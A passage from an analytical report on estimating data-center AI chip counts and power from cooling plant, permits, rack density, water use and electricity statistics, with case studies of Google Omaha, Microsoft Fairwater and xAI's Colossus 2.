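The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lighting. It must be between 1 and the peak PUE, because the cooling plant must remove all the heat from the computers but never has to remove more heat than the power the whole facility draws.

Epoch AI estimated that 121 air-cooled chillers at xAI's Colossus 2 could support 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW each. At 2.09 kW per B200, each chiller is enough for nearly 800 chips. Miscounting a few chillers makes little difference at a site this size, but an error in the estimated capacity per chiller matters much more because it affects all 121.

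According to Epoch AI, the specifications would allow the true cooling capacity to be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on the operating point. TechSpot attributes this uncertainty to fan speed, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that an analyst can count fans in an image but can't tell how fast they turn.

Epoch AI reports much smaller errors in practice. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. But Epoch AI had tuned the model using the reference data, and the largest error was higher before the tuning, so the good fit is limited evidence that the model will work at a new site.

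Epoch AI expects 80% of IT power estimates for individual sites to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, although all the reference cases were within a factor of 1.3. If the model gives 100 MW for a building full of B200s, the 80% range is about 71 to 140 MW, or 34,000 to 67,000 chips. If the errors follow a lognormal distribution, about one estimate in 20 will be off by more than a factor of 1.67.

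### Checking the model at Omaha

Google's data center in Omaha provides one of the few public checks on the model. Epoch AI shows an image of a building there with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and reports a model output of 210.5 MW of cooling. It compares this with the 144,480 gallons a minute in the site's permit document. By industry convention, three gallons a minute make one cooling-tower ton, which is 4.396 kilowatts of heat. The permit figure therefore converts to 48,160 tons, or 212 MW, within 1% of the model's output.

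However, the permit figure covers two buildings. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft from Nebraska's environmental regulator, lists 14 towers in Buildings 1 and 2. Each tower has two cells that each circulate 5,160 gallons a minute. Seven towers would circulate 72,240 gallons a minute, which corresponds to only 106 MW of heat.

Most likely, Epoch AI ran the model on all 14 towers and the caption describes only half of them. In that case, the model gave 15.0 MW per tower, very close to the 15.1 MW implied by the permit. If the model gave 210.5 MW for only seven towers, it was too high by a factor of two.

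Other evidence supports the lower capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building's IT power at 79 MW, or about 95 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. The backup generators are also about the right size for that load. At full load, the 81 main generators in the permit burn fuel at a rate of 591 MW. Large diesel generators convert roughly 38% of that to electricity, or about 225 MW in total and 112 MW per building.

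Each building also appears to have a spare tower. The ratio of cooling capacity to IT power is 106 MW to 79 MW, or 1.34, which is too high if the peak PUE is 1.2. If one tower is in reserve, the other six can remove 91 MW and the ratio falls to 1.15.

The conversion from gallons to megawatts assumes that the water cools by 10°F (5.6°C) in the tower, so the permit doesn't provide a measured cooling capacity either. If the water cooled by 12°F, the same flow would carry away 20% more heat. The match at Omaha therefore shows that the model can predict a tower's nominal size from its fans, but not how much heat Google removes.

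Permits can also reveal cooling equipment before it is visible. In July 2026, the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment issued a notice, *Westwood Solutions LLC*, that proposed allowing 24 more two-cell towers. Westwood is the company that holds the Omaha permits. If the new towers matched the existing ones, they would add 363 MW of cooling, enough for about 270 MW of IT power at the current ratio. Epoch AI expects the two buildings Google hasn't started yet to add 158 MW, so Google may be planning a larger expansion, or the notice may include towers for an existing building.

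### When the model fails

Epoch AI's largest published error came from misidentifying cooling equipment. At Fairwater, Microsoft's data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, it mistook the fans for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW. It rejected that estimate as unrealistic for a building of that size and later learned that the equipment was air-cooled condensers. Lockwood calls them closed-loop dry coolers, housed in two "fins" that extend from a separate cooling building.

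The error is easy to reproduce with Fairwater, which has 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure*. The Omaha permit implies that each 5.5-meter fan removes about 7.6 MW of heat, and each Fairwater fan covers 23% more area. If Fairwater's fans were cooling-tower fans and removed heat at the same rate per unit area, all 172 would remove about 1.6 GW.

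Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now estimates 369 MW of IT power, about 2.1 MW per fan. It bases this on images, company disclosures, regulatory filings and chip data, and doesn't list the cooling model among its sources. The estimate is consistent with Lockwood's identification of Fairwater as a 450 MW facility, since a peak PUE of 1.2 would bring total power to 443 MW. The original mistake would have added more than 400,000 B200s to an estimate of the US total.

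That error was large enough to look absurd. But if an analyst misidentified only a few units at a site with several kinds of cooling, the total might be 30% too high and still seem plausible. Air permits can help analysts tell the types apart. The Omaha permit includes the cooling towers because the droplets they lose contain dissolved solids, which add up to about 5 tons of particulates a year. A dry cooler loses no droplets, so a regulator would have no reason to list it in a similar permit.

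The model can also miss a building completely. It does not currently cover Amazon's standard data center design, which has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as AI servers use more power in the same space.

### Colossus 2

A more public test of the method came on January 17, 2026, when Elon Musk wrote that Colossus 2 was operational and the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Two days later, Epoch AI replied that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell GPUs at full power, even in winter. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), a copy of a Tom's Hardware article, put the cooling capacity at 350 MW.

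At 2.09 kilowatts each, 550,000 B200s would need 1,150 MW of IT power. With 350 MW of cooling, the site could run at most 167,000. Even if the model's cooling estimate were too low by a factor of two, the limit would be about 335,000. The model wasn't precise enough to distinguish 350 MW from 450 MW, but Musk's claim was so far off that the estimate was still good enough to reject it.

SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February, provided better evidence when it prepared to go public. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1, describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 MW of "compute power" and a second of 110,000 GB300s with 220 MW. SpaceX expects the next phase to add at least 220,000 GB300s and over 400 MW.

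The filing gives a compute power of 130 MW for the first Colossus cluster of 100,000 H100s but doesn't define the term. That is 1.3 kilowatts per GPU, about what an H100 server draws per GPU without external switches and storage. Epoch AI also interprets the term as server power. The figure for the first cluster at Colossus 2 works out to 1.91 kilowatts per GPU, slightly more than the 1.83 that Epoch AI's factors imply.

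SpaceX also wrote that Colossus and Colossus 2 together provided about 1.0 GW. If the first site accounted for roughly 300 MW, then Colossus 2 had about 700 MW, more than four months after Musk announced a gigawatt. The two clusters already online add up to only 430 MW, so either part of the next phase was running or the total was overstated. A securities filing is more credible than a social media post because investors can sue over false statements, but these are still the company's own figures, not meter readings.

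Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives a timeline with IT power at several dates, ending at 946 MW in June 2026. It would be easy to take these figures as measurements of the cooling equipment that the filing then confirmed. But 210, 430 and 830 MW multiplied by 1.14, Epoch AI's IT overhead, give 239, 490 and 946 MW, exactly the figures in the timeline. The estimates from cooling are different:

| Date | Estimate from cooling | IT power in Epoch AI's timeline |
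|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025 | 200 MW | 239 MW |
| January 2026 | about 350 MW | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | no figure given | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | about 850 MW | 946 MW |

The cooling estimates for the first and last rows are 84% and 90% of the figures based on the filing. This is close for such a rough method, but both estimates are low. A site can't run at full power with less cooling than its computers need, so the model probably underestimated the equipment's capacity, or the images missed some of the equipment. For the first row, xAI may also have added chillers between the September image and the October start.

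Some of these comparisons are more independent than others. Epoch AI published the January estimate more than four months before the June filing, so the filing couldn't have influenced it. The September estimate appears in a timeline updated in August 2026, so it may or may not predate the filing. Epoch AI made the June estimate when it already knew that SpaceX expected about 830 MW, and it used the cooling count to judge whether the expansion had happened. SpaceX also presented the last 400 MW as a plan, so the filing can't confirm the 946 MW.

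Electricity supply provides another check, because xAI would struggle to run more chips than its turbines can power. In 2025, before the filing, SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* reported that seven 35 MW turbines, 245 MW in total, were operating at the former power plant that supplies the site. This is consistent with 200 MW of cooling and a first cluster of 210 MW. By mid-May 2026, Cleanview estimated 1.3 GW of turbines. Epoch AI calculates that the power equipment could support about 900 MW of IT power in June, close to its estimate from the cooling. The 440,000 GPUs implied by the filing would also fit this supply better than the 550,000 in Musk's claim.

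Epoch AI was less successful at forecasting how quickly the site would add capacity, which can't be determined by counting the fans in an image. In late 2025, it expected the site to pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026. In January, it moved the date to May. Its later timeline lists only 490 MW of IT power in April, so the first forecast was at least two months early.

### Spare units, weather and mobile coolers

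Operators install spare cooling units so that a breakdown doesn't stop the computers. If a building has seven towers but needs only five, an analyst who assumes it needs all seven will overestimate its IT power by 40%. The regression can't correct for this because a spare tower looks the same as any other.

Vapor can show which towers are in use. In January 2026, it was rising from five of the seven towers at each of two Google buildings in Iowa. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* concludes that the buildings were running close to full capacity. If the towers are the same size as Omaha's, five can remove about 75 MW of heat at their nominal rating, while a building with 79 MW of IT power produces roughly 90 MW at full load. Cold air would increase the towers' capacity, so the conclusion is reasonable, but a count of plumes can't establish the load precisely. In warm, dry weather, a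 working tower may have no visible plume.

Outside temperature matters even more for dry coolers, because the heat they can remove is roughly proportional to the temperature difference between the liquid and the outside air. If the liquid is at 45°C, the difference is 10°C on a 35°C afternoon and 40°C on a 5°C day. In principle, the same cooler could remove four times as much heat on the cold day, if the pumps and pipes could carry it. Chillers gain less capacity in cold weather because their compressors also limit how much heat they can remove.

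A hot-day rating indicates the maximum load a site can run all year, but the site may be able to run more in winter. An analyst who applied ratings for a Texas summer to a site in Inner Mongolia could undercount its chips. A state could also install more chips than its cooling can support in summer and turn some off on hot days. That would leave expensive hardware idle for part of the year, but an honest declaration would still include those chips.

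A site can also exceed the apparent limit by using mobile coolers. An operator can bring in trailer-mounted units much faster than it can build a permanent array, and an analyst may not have an image from the right month or may mistake the units for other trailers. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to have about 1,390 MW of cooling by February 2027 but projects 1,531 MW of IT power, assuming that mobile coolers make up the difference. That 141 MW difference would be enough for about 67,000 B200s.

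Idle cooling equipment could create the opposite problem if a state wanted to inflate its declaration, because unused chillers would be a relatively cheap way to make an empty building look full. Epoch AI's cost model assigns $26 billion per gigawatt to servers and networking. One 1.65 MW chiller therefore corresponds to about $43 million of computing equipment, and would cost far less than that.

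Thermal images can reveal cooling equipment that isn't running. SynMax (2026) flew a thermal drone over Fairwater's cooling array on August 20, 2026, because an industry database still listed its halls as under construction after Microsoft had declared the facility operational. Satellites can also carry thermal cameras, and unlike drones, they don't need access to the area. HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, has pixels 3.5 meters across, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A large cooling-tower fan would cover only one or two pixels, which might be enough to distinguish a warm row of towers from a cold one.

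### Water records

For sites with cooling towers, water bills provide a separate estimate of heat. Evaporating a million gallons a day removes about 106 MW, so a full Omaha building, which would need to remove about 90 MW, would evaporate around 850,000 gallons a day, or 310 million a year. Like annual electricity use, a year's water use gives only a minimum for the installed equipment.

The water bill also includes water that doesn't evaporate. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so operators have to drain some and replace it. Omaha's permit limits dissolved solids to 3,200 parts per million. If the incoming water has 400, the operator can concentrate it eightfold and must drain about an eighth of what it takes in. An analyst who assumed that all the water evaporated would overestimate the heat removed by evaporation by 14%. Towers also lose some heat by warming the air directly, particularly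 in winter, and an estimate based on evaporation misses that heat.

The Omaha permit lists a circulation rate of 144,480 gallons a minute, or 208 million gallons a day. The same water passes through the towers repeatedly, and at full rated capacity only about 1% evaporates on each pass. Treating the circulation rate as water consumption would overestimate the heat about a hundredfold.

Water records are of little use at sites that don't evaporate much water. Flatwater Free Press' *Data centers can guzzle serious water* reports that Google chooses between evaporative cooling and closed-loop chillers based on the water available, and that Meta uses both at its site in Sarpy County, Nebraska. Microsoft (2025) plans to use mostly zero-water cooling at its new facilities in southeast Wisconsin. Lockwood reports that over 90% of Fairwater uses dry cooling, so an analyst estimating its power from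 water use alone would miss nearly all of its chips.

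## Rack power density and liquid cooling as signs of AI use

A large cooling plant shows that a building can run a lot of computers, but not that they are for AI. Racks of AI servers can draw many times more power than ordinary racks, and the newest AI servers need liquid piped to each chip. High power per rack or liquid piped to the chips is therefore some evidence that a building holds accelerators.

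### Why AI racks are dense

Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The fastest links run over copper, which carries such signals for only a meter or two, so engineers fit as many chips as they can into one rack. Each of the 72 GPUs in the Vera Rubin NVL72, the 2026 successor to the GB200 rack, can exchange 3.6 terabytes a second with the others, according to Nvidia. The rack's links to the rest of the data center provide 0.4 terabytes a second per GPU.

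All the power a rack draws becomes heat inside one cabinet, and air can remove only a limited amount of it. In a design guide for H100 clusters, Nvidia (2023) calls for at least 4.4 cubic meters of air a minute per kilowatt. A rack of four H100 servers, drawing 40.8 kilowatts, needs about 180 cubic meters a minute. A GB200 rack at 132 kilowatts would need nearly 590. That air would have to move at about 26 km/h to get through the front of a cabinet 60 centimeters wide and 2.2 meters tall. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of air speed, so moving 3.2 times as much air takes about 34 times the fan power.

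Many in the industry would switch to liquid cooling long before that point. In a survey reported in Uptime Institute's *DLC adoption remains slow and steady* (2025), most respondents thought air cooling became too costly or inefficient somewhere above 20 kilowatts per rack.

### Direct-to-chip cooling

The usual alternative is direct-to-chip cooling. Each chip sits under a cold plate, a hollow metal block with coolant flowing through it. The coolant carries the heat to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. The heat exchanger transfers the heat to a separate water loop, which takes it to the chillers, cooling towers or dry coolers. Nvidia's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* specifies a coolant flow of at least 1.5 liters a minute per kilowatt. At that minimum rate, a GB200 rack would need about 200 liters of coolant a minute,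 compared with 590,000 liters of air.

The coolant can also be warm. Nvidia designs its racks for coolant that arrives at 45°C, which is hotter than the outdoor air in almost any climate, so dry coolers can often cool it without chillers. For air-cooled servers, the H100 guide recommends supply air at 27°C or below, which a building can provide on a 35°C afternoon only with chillers or evaporation.

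Few halls rely on liquid cooling alone. The GB200 version of Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a reference design for clusters, combines liquid and air cooling. The Vera Rubin rack has no fans in its compute trays, but Nvidia's hall design still includes air handlers for other equipment.

### Power per rack

The power density of ordinary racks has changed slowly. Donnellan and colleagues found that 4–5 kilowatts was still the most common density in 2026, as it has been for more than a decade. When operators gave the most common density at their own site, the answers averaged 11 kilowatts, or 7.8 without a few very dense facilities. Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density?* cites a much higher 2026 average of 27 kilowatts from a survey by AFCOM, an association of data-center managers. Survey averages evidently depend a lot on who responds.

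Manufacturers' figures are more useful for AI racks. Nvidia's reference designs put four servers in a rack for the B300 and eight for the Rubin NVL8. For the Vera Rubin NVL72, Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows for 227 kilowatts of cooling per rack, while GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists up to 240.

| Rack | Accelerators | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers | none | 4–5 kW most common |
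| One H100 server | 8 | 10.2 kW |
| Four H100 servers | 32 | 40.8 kW |
| Four B300 servers | 32 | about 56 kW |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 125–135 kW |
| Eight Rubin NVL8 servers | 64 | about 225 kW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 227–240 kW |

Nvidia also gives a "cabinet TDP" of 330 kilowatts for the Vera Rubin NVL72 and 198 kilowatts for an earlier rack design. These are probably limits for sizing cables and pipes. Nvidia's example campus has 1,536 GPU racks and a compute load of 240 megawatts, which is 156 kilowatts per rack even with cooling equipment included.

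Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 spreads its 384 Ascend packages over 12 racks and puts the switches in four more. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the whole system at nearly 600 kilowatts, so the average is about 37 kilowatts per rack, slightly less than for a rack of four H100 servers. ChinaTalk's calculation compares that total with 145 kilowatts for the GB200 NVL72, treating both systems as single racks. Huawei connects its racks with optical fiber, which reaches much farther than copper but uses more power. High density is thus a design choice, and a test based on Nvidia's latest racks could miss Huawei's largest systems.

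### Power per square meter

If each rack takes up 2.5 square meters of a data hall, including its share of the aisles, a hall of 1,000 square meters has room for 400 racks. Conventional racks at 5 kilowatts each would draw 2 megawatts, or 2 kilowatts per square meter. GB200 racks would draw 53 megawatts, or 53 kilowatts per square meter. Even if three quarters of the AI hall went to switches, CDUs and empty space, its power density would still be more than six times that of the conventional hall.

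This difference is much smaller if the analyst knows only the size of the building. Nvidia's example campus draws 263 MW in total and has a building of about 90,000 square meters, which works out to 2.9 kilowatts per square meter. A conventional data center of that size that used half its floor for halls would hold about 18,000 racks. At 5 kilowatts per rack and a PUE of 1.4, it would draw 126 MW, or 1.4 kilowatts per square meter. The difference is therefore about twofold, compared with 26-fold between full halls, because the AI building uses so much of its area for things other than GPU racks.

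Satellite images make the comparison harder still because they show the roof but not the number of floors. Nvidia's base design has one story, and a conventional data center with two stories would draw almost as much power per square meter of roof. Khazna's planned 100 MW facility in Ajman, with a footprint of 100,000 square meters, comes to only 1 kilowatt per square meter. A moderate figure is therefore not informative, though a very high one still is, such as the 10 MW in 2,000 square meters that Koopmanschap and Barten consider.

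### Drawings, orders and dry coolers

Pipework drawings could settle whether a hall has liquid cooling. Conventional halls also need chilled water, but their pipes usually stop at air handlers along the walls, whereas direct-to-chip cooling needs branches to every row of racks. Pipe size also indicates capacity. At Nvidia's flow rate, 10 MW of racks needs 15,000 liters a minute, which requires a main about 36 centimeters across at a typical speed of 2.5 meters a second. Structural drawings are less specific, because a floor strong enough for four H100 servers, which weigh more than half a ton without the cabinet, would also suit heavy storage racks.

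Orders for coolant distribution units (CDUs) would also be good evidence. Supermicro sells a 1.3 MW unit that stands in a row of racks, so a 10 MW hall would need eight, plus any spares. TrendForce's *Liquid Cooling Becomes Standard for High-End AI Infrastructure* (2026) names four major suppliers of cold plates, few enough for investigators to approach them all. But the suppliers' records might identify a server manufacturer instead of the final site. A state could also set up its own production of pumps and cold plates far more easily than of chips.

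The most suggestive sign visible from outside is a large array of dry coolers in a hot place with no cooling towers or chillers. Such a plant can't keep air-cooled servers at 27°C in summer, but it can serve racks designed for coolant at 45°C. However, the chillers may be indoors, as in Nvidia's example design, which puts them in two utility buildings next to the dry coolers. Dry coolers also suit ordinary data centers in cool climates.

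### How common is liquid cooling?

How common liquid cooling is depends on whether one counts operators or chips. In Uptime Institute's 2025 survey, 22% of 512 operators used direct liquid cooling somewhere in their data centers, while 75% used air units along the perimeter of the hall. Only 2% of respondents were in China. Uptime surveyed cooling again in 2026, but only subscribers can see the results.

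The market-research firm TrendForce counts by AI hardware and gets higher figures. Its *Liquid Cooling to Scale in AI Data Centers* (August 2025) projected that the share of AI data centers with liquid cooling would rise from 14% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. A year later, TrendForce gave the share among AI chips as about 33% in 2025 and 53% in 2026, approaching 60% in 2027. Google uses liquid cooling in more than 80% of its AI servers.

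Based on TrendForce's figures, about 47% of AI chips in 2026 still don't have liquid cooling. TrendForce is probably counting only each year's new chips. If so, the share of all installed chips without liquid cooling is higher, because most chips from 2024 and 2025 used air cooling.

### AI halls that look ordinary

An operator can easily make H100s look like conventional computing by spreading them across more racks. Under Nvidia's guide, customers can install four, two or one of its H100 servers per rack, depending on the power and cooling available. One server per rack gives a density of 10.2 kilowatts, within the 10–14 kilowatt range that 14% of operators in the 2026 survey gave as their most common density. With one server per rack, 100,000 H100s would need 12,500 racks, instead of 3,125 with four. At 2.5 square meters per rack, they would take up about 31,000 square meters of hall instead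 of 8,000.

Spreading the servers out need not slow them much. Nvidia allows up to 50 meters of cable between a server and its first switch, though it recommends 30, and it allows 500 meters between switches. A group of 32 servers, one per rack, would fit within the 50-meter limit if the operator arranged the rows carefully, and many such groups could share a building.

Lower-power chips are even easier to disguise. Nvidia rates the H20, a chip it designed for China under US export controls, at 400 watts. If the other components draw as much power as those in an H100 server, a server with eight H20s needs about 7.8 kilowatts, the same as the survey's average for typical racks. Many servers that run trained models also use modest numbers of air-cooled chips. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor cooling equipment to examine.

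Even the densest racks can go undetected in retrofitted halls. Supermicro offers liquid-to-air units of 180 and 240 kilowatts for buildings without a water supply for cooling. They move heat from the cold plates into the air of the hall, where the existing air handlers remove it, so the cooling plant on the roof looks the same from outside. Because one 132-kilowatt rack uses as much cooling as 26 ordinary racks, much of the hall stays empty and its average power density barely changes.

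### Dense halls that aren't for AI

Scientific supercomputers also have dense racks and liquid cooling. Donnellan and colleagues found that the main reasons for racks above 50 kilowatts were AI training and scientific and engineering computing. Below 50 kilowatts, business software such as databases dominated. Across all densities, 59% of operators named such software as a reason for their densest racks, while 21% named AI training and 21% running generative AI models.

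A supercomputer with only CPUs would be a false positive for someone counting AI chips, but some supercomputers use the same GPUs as AI racks. Nvidia's liquid-cooled Vera Rubin NVL4, for example, has two CPUs and four GPUs of the type in its AI racks. Nvidia sells it for scientific simulation and also advertises it for training AI models. An agreement that covered chips by type would require a state to declare these GPUs whatever it used them for.

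Bitcoin mines are a larger source of error. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an EIA count of 137 US mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, including sites of up to 500 MW. Some mines have water-cooled machines and dry coolers outside. If a tenth of that capacity were liquid-cooled and an analyst mistook it for AI, the US estimate would be too high by about 410,000 B200s, assuming a PUE of 1.2. Mines can shut down at short notice, so they have little need for backup generators. This helps to distinguish them from AI sites, although some AI sites now have only partial backup. Former mines are harder to classify. Core Scientific, the company behind the Denton campus, was a bitcoin miner before it began housing AI servers for CoreWeave.

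### From probability to chip count

Finding liquid cooling raises the probability of AI use much more than failing to find it lowers it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain large hall is mainly for AI, and that 53% of AI halls have liquid cooling, which is TrendForce's figure for chips, while 5% of other halls do, which is a guess. If the analyst finds liquid cooling, the probability rises to 82%. If a thorough inspection finds none, it falls only to 17%. The first result is sensitive to the guess. If 15% of other halls have liquid cooling, finding it raises the probability only to 60%.

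Even a confident identification of AI use gives little information about the number of chips, because rack density doesn't appear in either formula for the chip count. A hall with 10 MW of IT power can run about 6,900 H100s whether the operator installs one server per rack or four. Density mainly helps in estimating s, because high density suggests that accelerators use most of a hall's power. It can also narrow down the chip type, and hence p, since a rack drawing more than 100 kilowatts is very unlikely to contain H100s.

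Power per GPU still varies widely among dense, liquid-cooled racks. Nvidia's reference design allots 1.2 MW to eight GB200 racks with 576 GPUs, or 2.08 kilowatts per GPU, almost exactly the value of p calculated earlier. (The two aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI used a GB200 reference design for its IT overhead.) Supermicro allots 5 MW to 1,152 Vera Rubin GPUs, or 4.3 kilowatts each, although its figure may include cooling. At these rates, 10 MW of such racks could hold 4,800 GB200 GPUs or 2,300 Vera Rubin GPUs. An inspector inside the hall could determine the number by identifying the model and counting the racks, since both types hold 72 GPUs.

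## Separating accelerators from other computing

An inspector can determine the accelerator share, s, for one hall by looking at the racks. A national chip count requires an average of s across all the country's data centers, which public statistics rarely provide. The country figures in Our World in Data's *Share of total electricity demand coming from data centers* (2026) combine AI servers with general-purpose ones and, according to the data notes, can't be used to produce a separate estimate for AI.

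The chip count is proportional to s, so a percentage error in s produces the same percentage error in the count. Suppose a country's data centers use 10 TWh a year at an average PUE of 1.4, which leaves 815 MW for computing equipment. If s is 15%, that is enough to run 84,000 H100s at full load. If s is 35%, it is enough for 197,000, or 2.3 times as many. A country that had 197,000 could declare 84,000 and attribute the rest of the electricity to web servers.

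### What else draws the power

Servers account for about 60% of the electricity in modern data centers, storage for about 5% and network equipment for up to 5%, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Cooling takes from 7% at efficient hyperscale sites to over 30% at inefficient corporate ones. Most servers have no accelerators and run websites, email, payment systems and company databases.

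Some non-AI computing, such as scientific simulation and video compression for streaming services, also uses GPUs or similar custom chips. A GPU used to compress video could later run an AI model. Market researchers don't all define AI chips the same way. Omdia forecasts many more custom accelerators than IDC does, and Smith and colleagues suggest that Omdia may be counting chips for uses other than AI.

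### Building up the share from shipments

Smith et al. and the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) both model consumption from server shipments, so the share of modeled IT power used by accelerated servers is an estimate of s.

Smith and colleagues estimate that the United States had 30.9 million servers in 2024, of which 4.2 million (14%) were accelerated. Accelerated servers accounted for a larger share of electricity use because they draw more power than other servers. Smith and colleagues put the average draw of a server with custom AI chips at 950 watts that year. If all 4.2 million accelerated servers averaged 950 watts, they would have used 35 TWh, or 26% of the 132 TWh used by IT equipment. At an average of 1.5 kilowatts, their share would be 42%.

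Published shares also differ because they have different denominators:

| Estimate | Share of all data-center electricity | Share of server electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, world, 2025 | 21% | 33% |
| Gartner, world, 2026 | 31% | 47% |
| IEA, world, 2025 | 29–32% | |
| Smith and colleagues, US, 2030 | 55% | 84% |

The accelerator share of IT power lies between the two columns because IT power includes storage and networks but excludes cooling. For 2030, Smith and colleagues project an average PUE of 1.36 and that AI servers will use 55% of all data-center electricity, which would be 75% of IT electricity. Using that 75% would slightly overestimate the number of accelerators because their AI category includes some servers without accelerators.

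Gartner's 31% for 2026 is AI servers' share of all data-center electricity, including cooling, so their share of IT electricity is higher. If storage and networks take another tenth of the total and Gartner counts them as infrastructure, AI servers use about 41% of IT electricity. Assuming s = 1 would then overcount the chips about 2.4-fold, not threefold as the 31% figure would suggest. Using 31% as s and then dividing by PUE would remove the cooling twice and undercount the chips by about a quarter.

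The IEA row comes from projections. The IEA expects AI-focused data centers to use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times their 2025 consumption, so the 2025 figure must have been below 155 TWh. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the agency by Kauf (2026), shows conventional data centers growing by 40% over the same period. Working back from the 2030 total of 950 TWh leaves about 139 TWh for AI-focused sites in 2025. This estimate covers whole buildings, so it includes cooling and any ordinary servers at those sites but excludes accelerators in conventional data centers.

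### Comparing chip sales with the total

The other common approach starts with all the AI chips ever sold and calculates how much power they would need. Subtracting this from the total for all data centers leaves the power for everything else. Epoch AI estimates that chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW, including cooling. Gartner puts the world's data-center power demand that year at 104 GW, so AI's share would be 29%.

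The two figures used to calculate a share must measure the same kind of power. Gartner's 447 TWh for 2025 averages out to only 51 GW, so its 104 GW is presumably closer to peak demand or capacity. Dividing Epoch AI's 30 GW by the 51 GW average would give 59%, which is far too high because the 30 GW is calculated with every chip at its rated power, and many of the chips sold in 2025 ran for only part of the year.

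The sales figures also have errors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes a series compiled from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. It covers five large manufacturers and leaves out smaller ones such as Cerebras. Estimating a country's share of the chips also requires knowing where they are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, Epoch AI has traced about 78% of them to an owner, but an owner such as Google has data centers in many countries.

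A more basic problem is the same circularity that affects Berkeley Lab's electricity totals. Suppose sales data indicate that a country has N chips. The analyst calculates their share of its IT power as

s = N × p × u × PUE × 8,760 hours / E

Putting this s into the energy formula gives

chips = (E / 8,760 hours) × s / (PUE × u × p) = N

E cancels, so the analyst would get N back whatever the meters showed. The same happens with a share calculated from accelerator shipments. Smith and colleagues' latest estimates of past US consumption are slightly lower than Berkeley Lab's earlier ones, even though no meter reading had changed, mainly because the reported GPU shipments for 2023 and 2024 fell.

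### Estimating the other computing instead

An analyst can avoid this circularity by estimating the conventional load separately and subtracting it from metered consumption. Data on shipments of ordinary servers and on the country's consumption before the AI boom would help with that estimate. If the total is accurate, the percentage error in the accelerator load is the percentage error in the conventional load multiplied by (1 − s) / s, where s is the accelerators' share of the total. A 10% error in the conventional load causes a 57% error in the accelerator load when s is 15%, a 19% error when s is 35%, and a 3% error when s is 75%. The method is weak where accelerators are a small share of the load, but it will improve as that share grows.

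Forecasters disagree about how fast the conventional load is growing. Gartner expects conventional servers to use 1% more electricity in 2026, while the IEA earlier projected that their use would grow by 9% a year. At s = 35%, assuming one year of growth at 9% rather than 1% changes the accelerator estimate by about 14%.

Attributing all recent growth in data-center electricity consumption to AI overstates new accelerator capacity. The IEA reports that data-center consumption grew by around 70 TWh in 2025 and that consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50%. Those sites used an estimated 139 to 155 TWh that year, so their consumption rose by 46 to 52 TWh. Counting the full 70 TWh as AI would overstate that increase by 35% to 50%.

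### Bitcoin mining

Modern Bitcoin-mining machines use chips designed only for the calculation used in mining. They can't run AI models, so none of their electricity should be counted as accelerator power. But a large mine's steady power demand and outdoor cooling can resemble those of an AI data center.

EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) reports 10,275 MW of capacity at 101 of the 137 known US mining sites. EIA couldn't find a maximum load for the other 36, so total capacity was higher. Assuming 80% utilization, based on information from a few mines, EIA estimated that the 101 sites would use about 70 TWh a year. That is more than a third of Berkeley Lab's total for US data centers in 2024, which excludes mining. An analyst who applied Berkeley Lab's AI share to a metered total that included the mines would count many of them as AI.

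EIA also made a top-down estimate, starting from a University of Cambridge estimate that bitcoin mining used 67 to 240 TWh worldwide in 2023, based on the kinds of machines miners could profitably run. EIA assumed that 38% of this was in the United States, which gives 25 to 91 TWh. That share dates from January 2022 and may be too low. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) cites a later survey in which US companies accounted for 75% of the respondents' power use, but the respondents represented only about half of the network, and the survey assigned them to countries by headquarters.

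The Congressional Research Service gives a range of about 25 to 100 TWh for the electricity used by US cryptocurrency mining in 2024. The difference of 75 TWh could run 3.4 million B200s at full load for a year, assuming a PUE of 1.2. If an analyst had only a combined total for mines and data centers, the uncertainty about mining alone could therefore be too large for a useful national chip estimate.

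Thermal images don't distinguish AI accelerators from other computing hardware. SatVu (2025), which sells such images, published one of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The heat from its chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the site are active, but an AI campus could produce the same pattern.

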